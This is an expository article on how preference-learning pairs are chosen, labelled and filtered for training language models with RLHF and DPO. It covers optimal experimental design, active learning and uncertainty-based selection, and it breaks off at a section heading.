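# Removing poor response pairs from preference data, and how the choice of pairs limits preference learning

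## How comparison pairs are made, labelled and used in training

Preference learning comes late in the training of a language model, after the model has learned from a large body of text and, usually, from examples of good answers. An annotator, who may be a person or another AI model, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training then shifts the model towards the kind of response that annotators pick. Developers rely on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Telling a good answer from a bad one is also far easier than producing a good one, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

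A pair consists of two responses to the same prompt. An annotator compares them and labels one as chosen and the other as rejected. Labels cost money, and what a model learns depends on which pairs are labelled. A pair is suboptimal if the model would learn more from a label on another available pair, or if the pair harms training. Researchers have proposed many rules for avoiding suboptimal pairs, but they disagree about which pairs are suboptimal.

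### From a prompt to a choice of pairs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, such as a request to explain inflation to a twelve-year-old, so a developer who samples from it repeatedly gets a different text each time. The policy is the model under training, seen as this probability distribution, and the reference policy is the model as it was before preference training. On-policy responses are those sampled from the policy itself. Lambert reports that they are widely assumed to make the best training data because each family of models has its own writing style, but that the evidence for needing on-policy responses is thinly documented.

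A developer can form n(n−1)/2 pairs from n responses to the same prompt, since each response can be paired with n−1 others and n(n−1) counts every pair twice. Eight responses give 28 pairs and sixteen give 120. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* that their annotators took about 419 seconds to compare two long responses carefully. At that pace, one person would need more than three hours to compare 28 pairs and about fourteen hours to compare 120. Preference datasets often hold tens of thousands of prompts, so a person or an automated method has to choose which pairs to compare.

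### What training does with a label

Most methods rest on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how preferences arise. It gives each response a reward, a number for how good the response is, and makes the probability of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

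Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r is the reward. The margin is the difference between the two rewards. A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a margin of 3 gives it 95%.

Nobody observes r directly, so developers train a reward model to estimate it from labelled pairs. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss that training tries to reduce is

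$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. The loss falls as the reward model places the chosen response further above the rejected one. Only the difference matters: a constant added to every reward for a prompt changes nothing. A label therefore carries information about how two responses compare, and none about whether either is any good.

In the original procedure a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. A coefficient β sets the size of that penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They started from the policy that solves the penalised problem exactly and rearranged its formula, so that the reward of a response becomes β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends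 on the prompt alone, where π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy. The prompt's term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

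The gradient of this loss pushes the probability of each pair's chosen response up and that of its rejected response down, with a strength that depends on a weight. The weight is large when the policy still ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the policy separates the two responses. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once the policy's implied reward for the chosen response exceeds that for the rejected response by 3, the weight is below 0.05 and the pair has almost no further effect on the model. If a label contradicts what the policy has learned from the other pairs, the weight rises towards 1, so a wrong label can affect the model more than a right one.

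The loss constrains only the gap between the two responses, so it can decrease while both become less probable, as long as the rejected response's probability drops more. Researchers call a drop in the probability of chosen responses "likelihood displacement".

### Common pairing rules

The simplest way to make pairs is to draw two of the available responses at random and have them labelled. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as the standard DPO recipe, with both responses sampled from the reference policy. CH-Wang and colleagues object that random pairs are hard to judge because one response is rarely better than the other in every respect.

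A ranking yields many pairs at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, annotators ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and the researchers used all 6 to 36 pairs that the ranking implied. When they shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each response could appear in as many as eight separate updates. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved the problem. This was an early sign that the number of pairs overstates the amount of evidence, because 36 comparisons among nine texts overlap heavily.

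Other developers look for contrast by drawing on different models. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, kept a pool of 17 models and picked four at random for each of 63,967 instructions. GPT-4 scored the resulting 255,864 responses, which gave 340,025 pairs. Cui and colleagues wanted dissimilar responses, but they included weak and strong models from the same family so that writing style would not become a marker of quality. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses model size for part of the labelling. In those pairs, the chosen response comes from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and the rejected one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

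Best-versus-worst pairing matches the highest-scoring sampled response with the lowest-scoring one. A common variant pairs the best response with a random one from the rest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that under both rules, sampling more responses widens the score margin within pairs but leaves few comparisons among middling responses. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) instead proposes picking responses at set points of the score distribution, such as the mean and one or two standard deviations either side of it, which controls the margin directly.

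*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, October 2026), a report on a family of Japanese models, gives a full, current example. The researchers sampled four responses per prompt from the model they were about to train. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, acted as judge and scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, with up to two rejected responses where scores tied. The researchers kept a pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. For safety prompts, where the judge scored responses from 1 to 5, the top score had to be above 3 and the gap at least 1. They also dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because a model can otherwise learn to prefer longer responses. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller of two models and 144,131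 for the larger.

These rules keep at most two of the six pairs that four responses can form. Scores of 9, 9, 8 and 8 produce no pair because the gap is too small. Scores of 6, 4, 3 and 2 also produce none, despite a gap of 4, because the best response scores too low.

### What a label costs and how often annotators agree

Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human preference data costs about 500,000 dollars, with deliveries spread over six weeks, and expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. Careful projects also pay for several judgements of each pair. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, had three to five people judge each of more than 40,000 pairs, which implies at least 120,000 judgements.

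AI judges cost a fraction of this. The publisher Manning's summary of Lambert's chapter on synthetic data gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. *TaP* (2025) reports figures consistent with the part about noise. On 300 sampled comparisons, people agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, and language models did so more than 90% of the time. But high agreement among models is weak evidence of accuracy, because models can share a bias.

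Other reported rates of agreement between people are lower. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other in about 73% of cases, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed in about 77%. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, give 60% to 75% as the typical range.

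Measured agreement between annotators depends heavily on whether it is calculated before or after the data is cleaned. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two human-labelled datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.268 and 0.389. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but that figure covers only the pairs left after filtering. They kept the three closest votes on each pair and removed pairs on which even those three were far apart. Strict recruitment also raised agreement, so the filter does not account for the whole difference.

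Zhang and colleagues also examined why annotators disagreed. Simple mistakes were a lesser cause than factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear prompt, which contributed to over 75% of the disagreements they analysed. For example, one annotator wants a 50-word answer on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace, while another wants 350 words. A third label on such a pair gives one response a majority but doesn't establish which is better.

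People also sometimes disagree with their own earlier labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the difference is in the direction predicted by the Bradley-Terry model, in which labels become closer to random as the margin between the responses shrinks.

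### Four ways a pair can be poor

When the two responses are nearly identical, the annotator has little basis for choosing between them, and the label is close to arbitrary. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five open DPO datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the model agreed with the recorded label on only 70% to 80% of pairs. They suspect that near-identical responses are one reason, but the reward model's own errors must also account for some of the disagreement.

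A pair can also be too easy to judge. If one explanation of inflation is clear and the other breaks off after a sentence, every annotator will pick the first. A model that already ranks them correctly gains almost nothing from training on that label, which costs as much as any other. Best-versus-worst pairing helps avoid near-identical responses by seeking large gaps in quality, so it also tends to select these easy pairs.

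Some pairs contain two bad responses. As Lambert stresses, the chosen response is better only relative to the rejected one, and it may still be wrong. Wang and colleagues removed every pair that any annotator had marked as having no valid response. This may not have been necessary, since *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found in a test on mathematical problems that DPO on pairs of two incorrect answers still improved the model.

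Finally, the responses may differ in an irrelevant way. Suppose the better explanation of inflation is also three times as long. The label does not show whether the response was preferred for its quality or its length, so a model trained on thousands of such pairs can learn to write at length. The length-ratio rule in LLM-jp-4 addresses this problem, as does a limit of 100 tokens (the word fragments that models process) on the difference in length in parts of the *Olmo 3* data.

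### Two readings of learning capacity

A claim that better pairs let a model "learn more" can mean that the model needs fewer labels to reach a given result, or that it can reach a better result than before. The term "learning capacity", meaning what a training method can learn from a dataset, is ambiguous in the same way.

Melo and colleagues developed a method for selecting which prompts and pairs to label. It needed 33% fewer labels on one dataset and 68% fewer on another to match the fit of a reward model trained on randomly selected data. This leaves open whether random selection would have matched their method's fit if given more labels.

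Djuhera and colleagues offer evidence on the second. They filtered and combined their five datasets into a mixture 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and models trained on the mixture did better on key benchmarks. This did not reduce the labelling needed, since every pair already had a label. The gain also cannot be attributed to filtering alone, because the mixture included material that the best single dataset lacked.

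Researchers disagree about how to choose pairs. Statisticians treat labelling as an experiment and work out in advance how often annotators should see each possible pair. Advocates of active learning prioritise labelling the comparisons that the current model cannot predict. Those concerned about noisy labels discard pairs whose responses are close in quality, and some add that training on very similar responses can make good ones less probable. Some researchers think the chosen response must be good, while others think a clear difference is enough, even between two weak responses. Another approach is to build pairs that differ only in one relevant respect. Sceptics say that random pairing often works about as well, and that filters can remove useful comparisons.

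## The statistical case for choosing pairs before labelling

Each preference label is a noisy measurement of the difference in reward between two responses, and a developer can afford only a limited number. Statisticians have long studied how best to allocate a fixed number of measurements, in a field called optimal experimental design. The value of labelling a pair depends on which other pairs are labelled. Ten pairs whose responses differ in the same way largely repeat one measurement, so a developer should choose the whole set of pairs together.

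In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) apply this theory to DPO. They note that responses are cheap to generate but human labels are not, and that developers often send comparisons to annotators in batches because coordinating people is expensive. They propose generating many responses per prompt and choosing the pairs before any are labelled. A sampling design D gives every possible pair, across all prompts, a probability of being sent to an annotator, and the budget n is the number of pairs drawn from D.

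Han and colleagues judge a design by the policy that DPO produces from the labels. They score a policy by J, the average true reward of its responses minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. J is also the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. The best possible policy, π\*, has the highest J, and a good design produces a trained policy π̂ whose J is only slightly lower.

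### The trace criterion

The criterion combines two matrices. The first is built from a sensitivity vector, g, computed for each pair. Each entry of g measures how much a small change in one of the model's parameters, θ, changes the margin that DPO computes from the policy. If the model's scores are linear in some set of features, g is β times the difference between the two responses' features. Near-identical responses have a g close to zero, so labelling them can barely affect the parameters.

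Averaging over the pairs that a design selects gives the design covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma_D = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pair} \sim D}\big[g\,g^{\top}\big]$$

vᵀΣ_D v is the average squared sensitivity of the selected pairs to moving the parameters in a direction v. If it is zero, none of the selected pairs is sensitive to that movement.

The other matrix describes the policy. The Fisher information matrix is

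$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[s\,s^{\top}\big], \qquad s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where the average runs over prompts and over responses from the policy. It measures how strongly the policy's output depends on each direction in parameter space. A small error in a direction with high Fisher information changes the model's responses a lot, while the same error elsewhere may hardly matter.

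The main theorem bounds the gap from both sides:

$$\frac{C_1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{+}\big)\;\le\;J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{C_2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{+}\big)$$

Both matrices are evaluated at θ\*, the parameters of the best policy. Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and Σ_D⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ_D, which inverts the matrix in every direction where it is not zero. C₁ and C₂ do not depend on n. The upper bound holds with high probability for a policy trained with DPO, once n is large enough. The lower bound holds on average over a range of possible true parameters, for any training method that learns from the same labels. Roughly, the trace adds up, over all directions, how much the policy depends on each direction divided by how well the design measures it.

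### Extra cost and a lower ceiling

Suppose that explanations of inflation vary only in clarity and accuracy, that each pair differs by one unit in exactly one of these features, and that the policy needs both equally. Ignoring β, I is the identity matrix, and the diagonal entries of Σ_D are the shares of pairs that differ in clarity and in accuracy. The trace is 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4 for a 50/50 split and 1/0.9 + 1/0.1 ≈ 11.1 for a 90/10 split. Since the gap scales with the trace divided by n, the 90/10 design needs about 2.8 times as many labels for the same result.

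With a 100/0 split, no pair differs in accuracy, so no number of labels will show how much annotators care about accuracy. Using the pseudoinverse would give this design an excellent-looking trace of 1, but only because the pseudoinverse leaves out the direction that nobody measured. The theorem therefore assumes coverage, meaning that the design puts some weight on every direction that comparisons could reveal.

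The example shows the difference between two meanings of learning capacity, the number of labels needed to reach a given result and the best result attainable. Moving from 50/50 to 90/10 increases the number of labels needed, while moving to 100/0 lowers the best attainable result. More labels can therefore make up for a filter that makes one kind of pair rare, but not for one that removes that kind altogether.

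The same limit can appear within a single prompt. If a model has a separate parameter for each of eight responses, the comparisons must link all eight, directly or through other responses. A developer who splits them into two groups of four and compares only within groups will never learn which group is better.

Some labels should still go to features that matter less. Suppose the diagonal entries of I are 9 for clarity and 1 for accuracy. A 50/50 split of the labels gives a trace of 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20, while the best split, 75/25, gives 12 + 4 = 16. The best shares are proportional to the square roots of the entries, so accuracy gets a quarter of the labels even though it has only a tenth of the total weight.

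### Why the bounds hold

The proof begins by relating the gap between policies to the error in parameters. Han and colleagues show that J(π\*) − J(π̂) equals β times the KL divergence of the trained policy from the best one, averaged over prompts. A KL divergence is approximately quadratic near its minimum, so the gap is roughly (β/2)ΔᵀIΔ, where Δ is the difference between the trained parameters and θ\*. The paper's assumptions keep the gap within constant factors of that expression even when Δ is not small.

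The next step is to find how large Δ is likely to be. DPO converges to parameters where the gradient of its loss is zero. Random variation in the labels shifts that point away from θ\* by the noise in the gradient divided by the curvature of the loss. The variance of a single label is p(1−p), where p is the probability that the annotator prefers the first response. This is at most 1/4, so the gradient noise has covariance at most Σ_D/4n, while the curvature is at least a constant times Σ_D. Dividing the noise covariance by the curvature twice leaves an error covariance of order Σ_D⁺/n, and weighting that by I gives the trace.

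The last step shows that the same limit applies to every training method. It uses the van Trees inequality, which limits the accuracy of any estimate by the information in the data plus any prior information. Since n comparisons provide at most nΣ_D/4 of information, the error cannot shrink faster than a constant times Σ_D⁺/n.

Both bounds depend on the same quantity, but they can be far apart. For nonlinear models, the constant in the upper bound grows with the number of learnable directions divided by the permitted probability of failure. With 128 directions and a 5% chance of failure, that factor alone is 2,560, so the theorem is better suited to ranking designs than to predicting how many labels a project will need.

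In practice, nobody knows θ\* before collecting labels, so Han and colleagues substitute the parameters of the reference policy. They reason that the KL penalty keeps the best policy close to the reference policy, so the matrices should be similar at both points. They prove that if every design's trace changes by at most a factor of C between the two, the design chosen at the reference policy has a trace at most C² times the minimum. C depends on how far apart the two policies are, so the guarantee weakens when training has to change the model substantially. The proof also assumes that every candidate design covers every direction. A design that puts all its weight on one pair can't cover more than one direction, so the result is safest for designs that spread their labels across pairs. In linear models, Σ_D does not depend on θ, so only I needs a substitute.

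### Tests of the criterion

Han and colleagues first used artificial data that fit their assumptions. They compared four designs: the best design given the true parameters, the design based on the reference policy, uniform sampling over all pairs, and drawing responses in proportion to their probability under the reference policy. The first two performed almost identically, while uniform sampling needed more labels. Drawing from the reference policy did poorly and, in the simpler of two settings, hardly improved as the budget grew.

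That last result is only weak evidence against random pairing of on-policy responses, even though this method also draws from the policy. The artificial reference policy concentrated its probability on a few members of a small set of responses, so the same ones were drawn repeatedly. A language model rarely writes the same long response twice.

The first test on a language model used GPT-2-large and IMDb film reviews, with a sentiment classifier to score the results. Each training run had only 175 labels. In one version, the researchers generated two responses for each of 1,000 prompts and chose 175 of the resulting pairs, while the baseline took the first 175. In the other, they generated eight responses for each of 175 prompts and chose one of the 28 possible pairs per prompt, while the baseline took the first two responses. The optimised designs gave a better trade-off between reward and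 KL divergence in both versions, over 30 independent runs in one and 80 in the other. Because the eight responses were sampled independently, taking the first two is equivalent to random pairing, so the second version is a fair test against random pairing, though at a very small scale.

The larger test used Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Han and colleagues represented each response by the model's internal activations at the response's last token, compressed to 128 numbers. They then used an optimisation algorithm to adjust the probabilities of 160,800 candidate pairs to lower the trace. They added a small constant to Σ_D so that unmeasured directions would still add to the trace. For budgets of 80,400 and 96,480 pairs, they trained one model on pairs drawn using the optimised probabilities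 and another on the first pairs in the dataset. They used GPT-4.1 to compare each model's responses with the dataset's own chosen responses, on 500 prompts at each of three sampling temperatures (settings for how varied the output is). The model trained on the optimised selection had the higher win rate at both budgets and all three temperatures.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The dataset has only one pair per prompt, so the experiment tested which prompts to keep, not how to pair several responses. Every pair already had a label, so the design saved no labelling. The first half of a dataset is also a poor baseline unless the data was shuffled. If the file groups its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the optimised design may have done better partly by sampling a better mixture of the two. The language-model experiments did not include a comparison with best-versus-worst pairing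 or with selection by model uncertainty. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small differences at a single temperature mean little.

The theory also does not closely match these models. It assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and that some setting of the parameters reproduces the best policy exactly, which is called realizability. The upper bound applies only above a minimum number of labels that grows with the number of parameters, and Pythia-2.8B has over 17,000 parameters for every pair in the pool. At that scale, the theorem's criterion is plausible, but the case for using it depends on the experiments.

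### How much a single comparison reveals

The exact information in a comparison is p(1−p) times ggᵀ, but the trace criterion leaves out the factor p(1−p). Han and colleagues replace this factor with constants, which is harmless when all margins are moderate. If margins reach 6, however, p(1−p) varies a hundredfold, from 0.25 down to 0.0025.

The effect appears even in a model with one parameter, where the reward is a single feature multiplied by a parameter whose true value is 1. The margin between two responses is then the gap d between their features, and the information in one comparison about the parameter is d²p(1−p), where p = σ(d).

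| Feature gap d | Chance that the better response wins | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

Labelling a pair of duplicates gives no information about the parameter, because the parameter has no effect on which one wins. A pair whose winner is nearly certain gives little, because the annotator would give the same answer under a wide range of parameter values. Information peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, and a pair with a gap of 6 gives about a fifth as much. Minimising the trace alone leaves out the factor p(1−p), so the information is just d², which keeps growing, and every label in this example would go to the widest gap available.

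*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version, in which information is the variance of the label multiplied by ggᵀ. It concludes that a good pair should combine similar quality with a large difference in sensitivity. These goals conflict when there is only one feature, since equal quality then means equal responses, but a pair can meet both when there are several. For example, one explanation of inflation may be much clearer and the other much more accurate, so that annotators split evenly between them. Each label then gives information about how people trade clarity against accuracy, unlike a label comparing two copies of the same text. CH-Wang and colleagues complain that random pairs are hard to judge because neither response is better in every respect, but on the statistical account such pairs can be among the most informative, provided that annotators' choices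 reflect a stable trade-off and not confusion.

### Generating more informative pairs

Han and colleagues select pairs from an existing pool, whereas Feng and colleagues use this result to change how a model generates pairs. In their method, PILAF, half of the pairs are two ordinary responses from the current policy. In the other half, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further away from the reference policy, and the other comes from a version pulled back towards it. At each token, the pushed version uses the scores (1+β)h − βh_ref and the pulled-back version uses (1−β)h + βh_ref, where h and h_ref are the scores that the current and reference models assign to possible next tokens. The pushed version favours responses that the policy implicitly rates highly, and the pulled-back version favours those it rates lower.

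In the exact form of the method, the mixture multiplies each pair's sampling frequency by a factor proportional to 1/(p(1−p)), where p is the preference probability calculated from the policy's own implied margin. This factor is 3.3 times as large for a pair with a margin of 2.4 as for a tied pair, which offsets the lower variance of labels at larger margins. When the policy is close to the best one, the information in the data is therefore proportional to the policy's Fisher information in every direction. Feng and colleagues also prove that a steepest-descent step on the DPO loss moves the parameters, to a first approximation, in the direction that raises J fastest.

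Proportional information makes the policy's performance predictable, but it does not always minimise the trace. In the earlier example with entries of 9 and 1, a 90/10 split of the labels gives proportional information. Its trace is 9/0.9 + 1/0.1 = 20, the same as for an even split and higher than the optimum of 16.

Feng and colleagues tested PILAF by training Llama-3.1-8B, with a reward model in place of human annotators. When the model generated a large new batch of pairs and then trained on it, PILAF finished with a J of −12.30, compared with −13.68 for random pairing and −13.37 for pairing the best response with the worst, as ranked by the policy's own implied reward. PILAF matched the final reward of these baselines with about 40% less training and correspondingly fewer labels. When the model generated new pairs at every training step, the rewards were much closer, at −4.88 for PILAF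 and −4.96 for random pairing. PILAF's main advantage there was staying closer to the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 15.4 against 21.5 for random pairing.

PILAF takes about 50% more computation to generate responses than random pairing, which matters little if people provide the labels. A larger concern is that its theory assumes labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model set up to label pairs that way meets the assumption exactly, but people may not. PILAF also has no advantage in the first round, when the policy and the reference policy are identical. The pushed and pulled-back versions are then identical too, so the method reduces to random pairing. The designs of Han and colleagues are meant for that first batch.

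### Designs with other goals

The optimal design depends on the goal. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also choose every pair before labelling, but they want a reward model that performs well even on its worst prompt. They measure the most reward that can be lost on any prompt by picking the response the model ranks first. Assuming that reward is linear in known features, they prove that their design's guarantee is within constant and logarithmic factors of the best possible. The guarantee depends on the number of labels and features, not on the number of candidate responses, so a developer can add candidates without weakening it.

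Scheid and colleagues also explain why a design should not simply favour good responses. Comparing two excellent responses with almost the same features yields very little information, while comparing one of them with a worse but different response yields more. Asking annotators to judge two bad responses does no harm, because only the quality of the final model counts.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) object that the criteria behind much of this work don't account for how far a margin is from zero. Standard designs reduce either the overall uncertainty about the parameters or the largest uncertainty about any one margin. But if two margins are each known to within 1 either way, an estimate of 3 settles which response is better, while an estimate of 0.5 does not. Zhao and Jun therefore divide the uncertainty about each margin by the margin's size,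 which directs labels to pairs whose order is still in doubt.

They give an example in which the difference is large. Suppose there are k independent features and k pairs, each testing one feature. One pair has a margin of ε and the rest have a margin of 1. A method that always reduces the largest uncertainty needs on the order of k/ε² labels to rank every pair correctly, because it keeps relabelling pairs whose order is already clear. A method that accounts for the margins needs on the order of k + 1/ε². With 100 features and an ε of 0.1, the first method needs 10,000 labels and the second needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

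There are two reasons for caution. Zhao and Jun's method needs some labels before it can choose the next pairs, so it loses the convenience of a single batch and moves towards selecting pairs by the model's uncertainty. It also aims to rank every pair correctly, however small the margin. In the example, about half of the 200 labels go to settling a margin of 0.1, where choosing the wrong response would lose only 0.1 of reward. There would be less reason to collect those labels if the design targeted J. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model that is better in their sense affects the policy trained from it.

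### When random selection of prompts fails

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, construct a case in which random selection fails badly compared with a careful design. There are N prompts with two responses each, and far fewer than N labels. In a two-dimensional feature space, the better response differs from the worse by (1, 0) for every prompt but one, where the difference is (−1/2, √3/2). The true parameters are α(1/2, √3/2), so every pair has the same margin, α/2.

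With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, a random selection misses the unusual prompt 99% of the time. Das and colleagues set α to 2 log(N−1), about 18.4 here, so that annotators pick the better response in 9,999 comparisons out of 10,000. There is then at least a 98% chance that the selection misses the unusual prompt and all 100 labels are correct. In that case, the labels contain no information about the second feature. The best-fitting parameters of the permitted size are (α, 0), which rank the responses correctly on ordinary prompts but in reverse on the unusual one. The resulting policy loses α/2, or about 9.2, on that prompt. Das and colleagues propose a method that repeatedly queries the prompt and pair with the greatest uncertainty, and they prove that its loss on the worst prompt shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels.

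The construction depends on several unusual conditions. Labels must be much scarcer than prompts, or the developer could label them all. Rewards must be so far apart that annotators almost never make mistakes. The loss must also be measured on the worst prompt, because averaged over all 10,000 it is less than 0.001. Each prompt has only two responses, so the result applies to the choice of prompts and not to random pairing within a prompt. Still, the construction shows how a random sample can leave a whole direction unmeasured. The unusual prompt can be identified from its features before any labelling, so a design chosen for coverage would include it in the first batch.

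## The case for labelling pairs the model is unsure about

In active learning, annotators label a small batch of pairs, the model trains on those labels, and the updated model helps to choose the next batch. The choice of pairs can therefore draw on earlier labels, unlike in a design fixed before labelling. Advocates argue that a model learns nothing from a label it could already predict. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a pair with a predictable winner to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which an observer learns little about how good either player is.

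If the argument is right, random pairing becomes more wasteful as training proceeds, since a better model can predict more of the labels.

### Uncertain outcomes and disagreeing models

A prediction near 50% can have two causes. Epistemic uncertainty, the only kind that is a reason to pay for a label, arises when the model has not yet trained on enough labels to predict what annotators prefer, and more data would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when annotators disagree with each other or choose arbitrarily, and it remains however many labels the model trains on.

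People often confuse two rules for choosing which pairs to label. The 50% rule picks pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%. The disagreement rule uses an ensemble, a set of reward models that all fit the existing labels, and picks the pairs on which their predictions differ most.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, separate the two kinds of uncertainty with a standard formula. If K reward models predict that the first response wins with probabilities p₁ to p_K, and the average of these is p̄, then

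$$\text{epistemic uncertainty} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

Here H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. It is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the outcome is certain. H(p̄) is the total uncertainty, and the average of the models' own entropies is the aleatoric part. For an ensemble of ten models, the formula gives these values in bits:

| Predictions of the ten models | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
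|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Five 95%, five 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| All 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The 50% rule treats the first two rows as equally good, although labels are useful only in the second. Duplicates belong in the top row because any reward model gives identical texts the same reward, so the margin is zero and the prediction is exactly 50%. The top row also includes coin-flips, pairs on which annotators split evenly, such as a 50-word and a 350-word answer about a necklace if half of all annotators want the short one. More labels don't move the prediction away from 50%, so the 50% rule can keep choosing these pairs for as long as they are available. The members of an ensemble may disagree about a coin-flip at first, but labels bring their predictions together at 50%, and the disagreement rule then chooses other pairs.

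The two rules are easy to confuse because the same formula can express either. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) measures disagreement as p(1−p), where p is the share of ensemble members that predict a win for the first option. If p is a single model's predicted probability, p(1−p) gives the 50% rule. Counting members this way also loses information, since predictions of 51% and 49% split an ensemble as evenly as predictions of 95% and 5%.

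Researchers who favour close comparisons usually apply other criteria too. Zhao and Jun describe near-ties as informative because they are the most ambiguous pairs, but their design also requires uncertainty about the margin. Shen and colleagues, like Feng and colleagues, look for pairs that combine an unpredictable outcome with a large difference in features. When Shen's group tested eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models, the rules that took account of both factors gave the strongest and most stable results.

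### Early experiments with games and robots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the disagreement rule to train agents for Atari games and simulated robots. People compared video clips one or two seconds long. The researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the three predictions varied most. The agents did better on some tasks when the researchers chose pairs at random instead. The researchers called their rule a crude approximation and suggested that future work estimate how much each answer would be worth.

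Two years later, in *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) explained one way uncertainty rules fail. Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast its owner wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. To divide that range in half, the robot would ask the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, but nobody can tell those speeds apart.

Robotics researchers often used a method called volume removal, which picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. With two options, a question's score is 2p(1−p), where p is the average predicted preference for one of them, so the method is a version of the 50% rule. Bıyık and colleagues proved that two identical options get the highest score. They argue that the method worked in practice only because the search for the best question tended to stop at other, more useful questions.

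Their replacement was the epistemic formula above, which they describe as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when answering. The subtraction penalises questions that people cannot answer reliably. The method also gives a natural point to stop, when no remaining question is worth asking.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on 15 people with two simulated tasks and on 12 people with a real robot. Each participant answered 30 questions, half from each method, without knowing which was which. Participants found the new questions easier on all three tasks. They also preferred the resulting behaviour on the two simulated tasks, where the researchers asked them to compare it. With simulated users, the new method learned faster than volume removal, but its questions led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random ones. Much of the improvement in ease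 therefore came from avoiding the defects of volume removal.

### Selecting small margins

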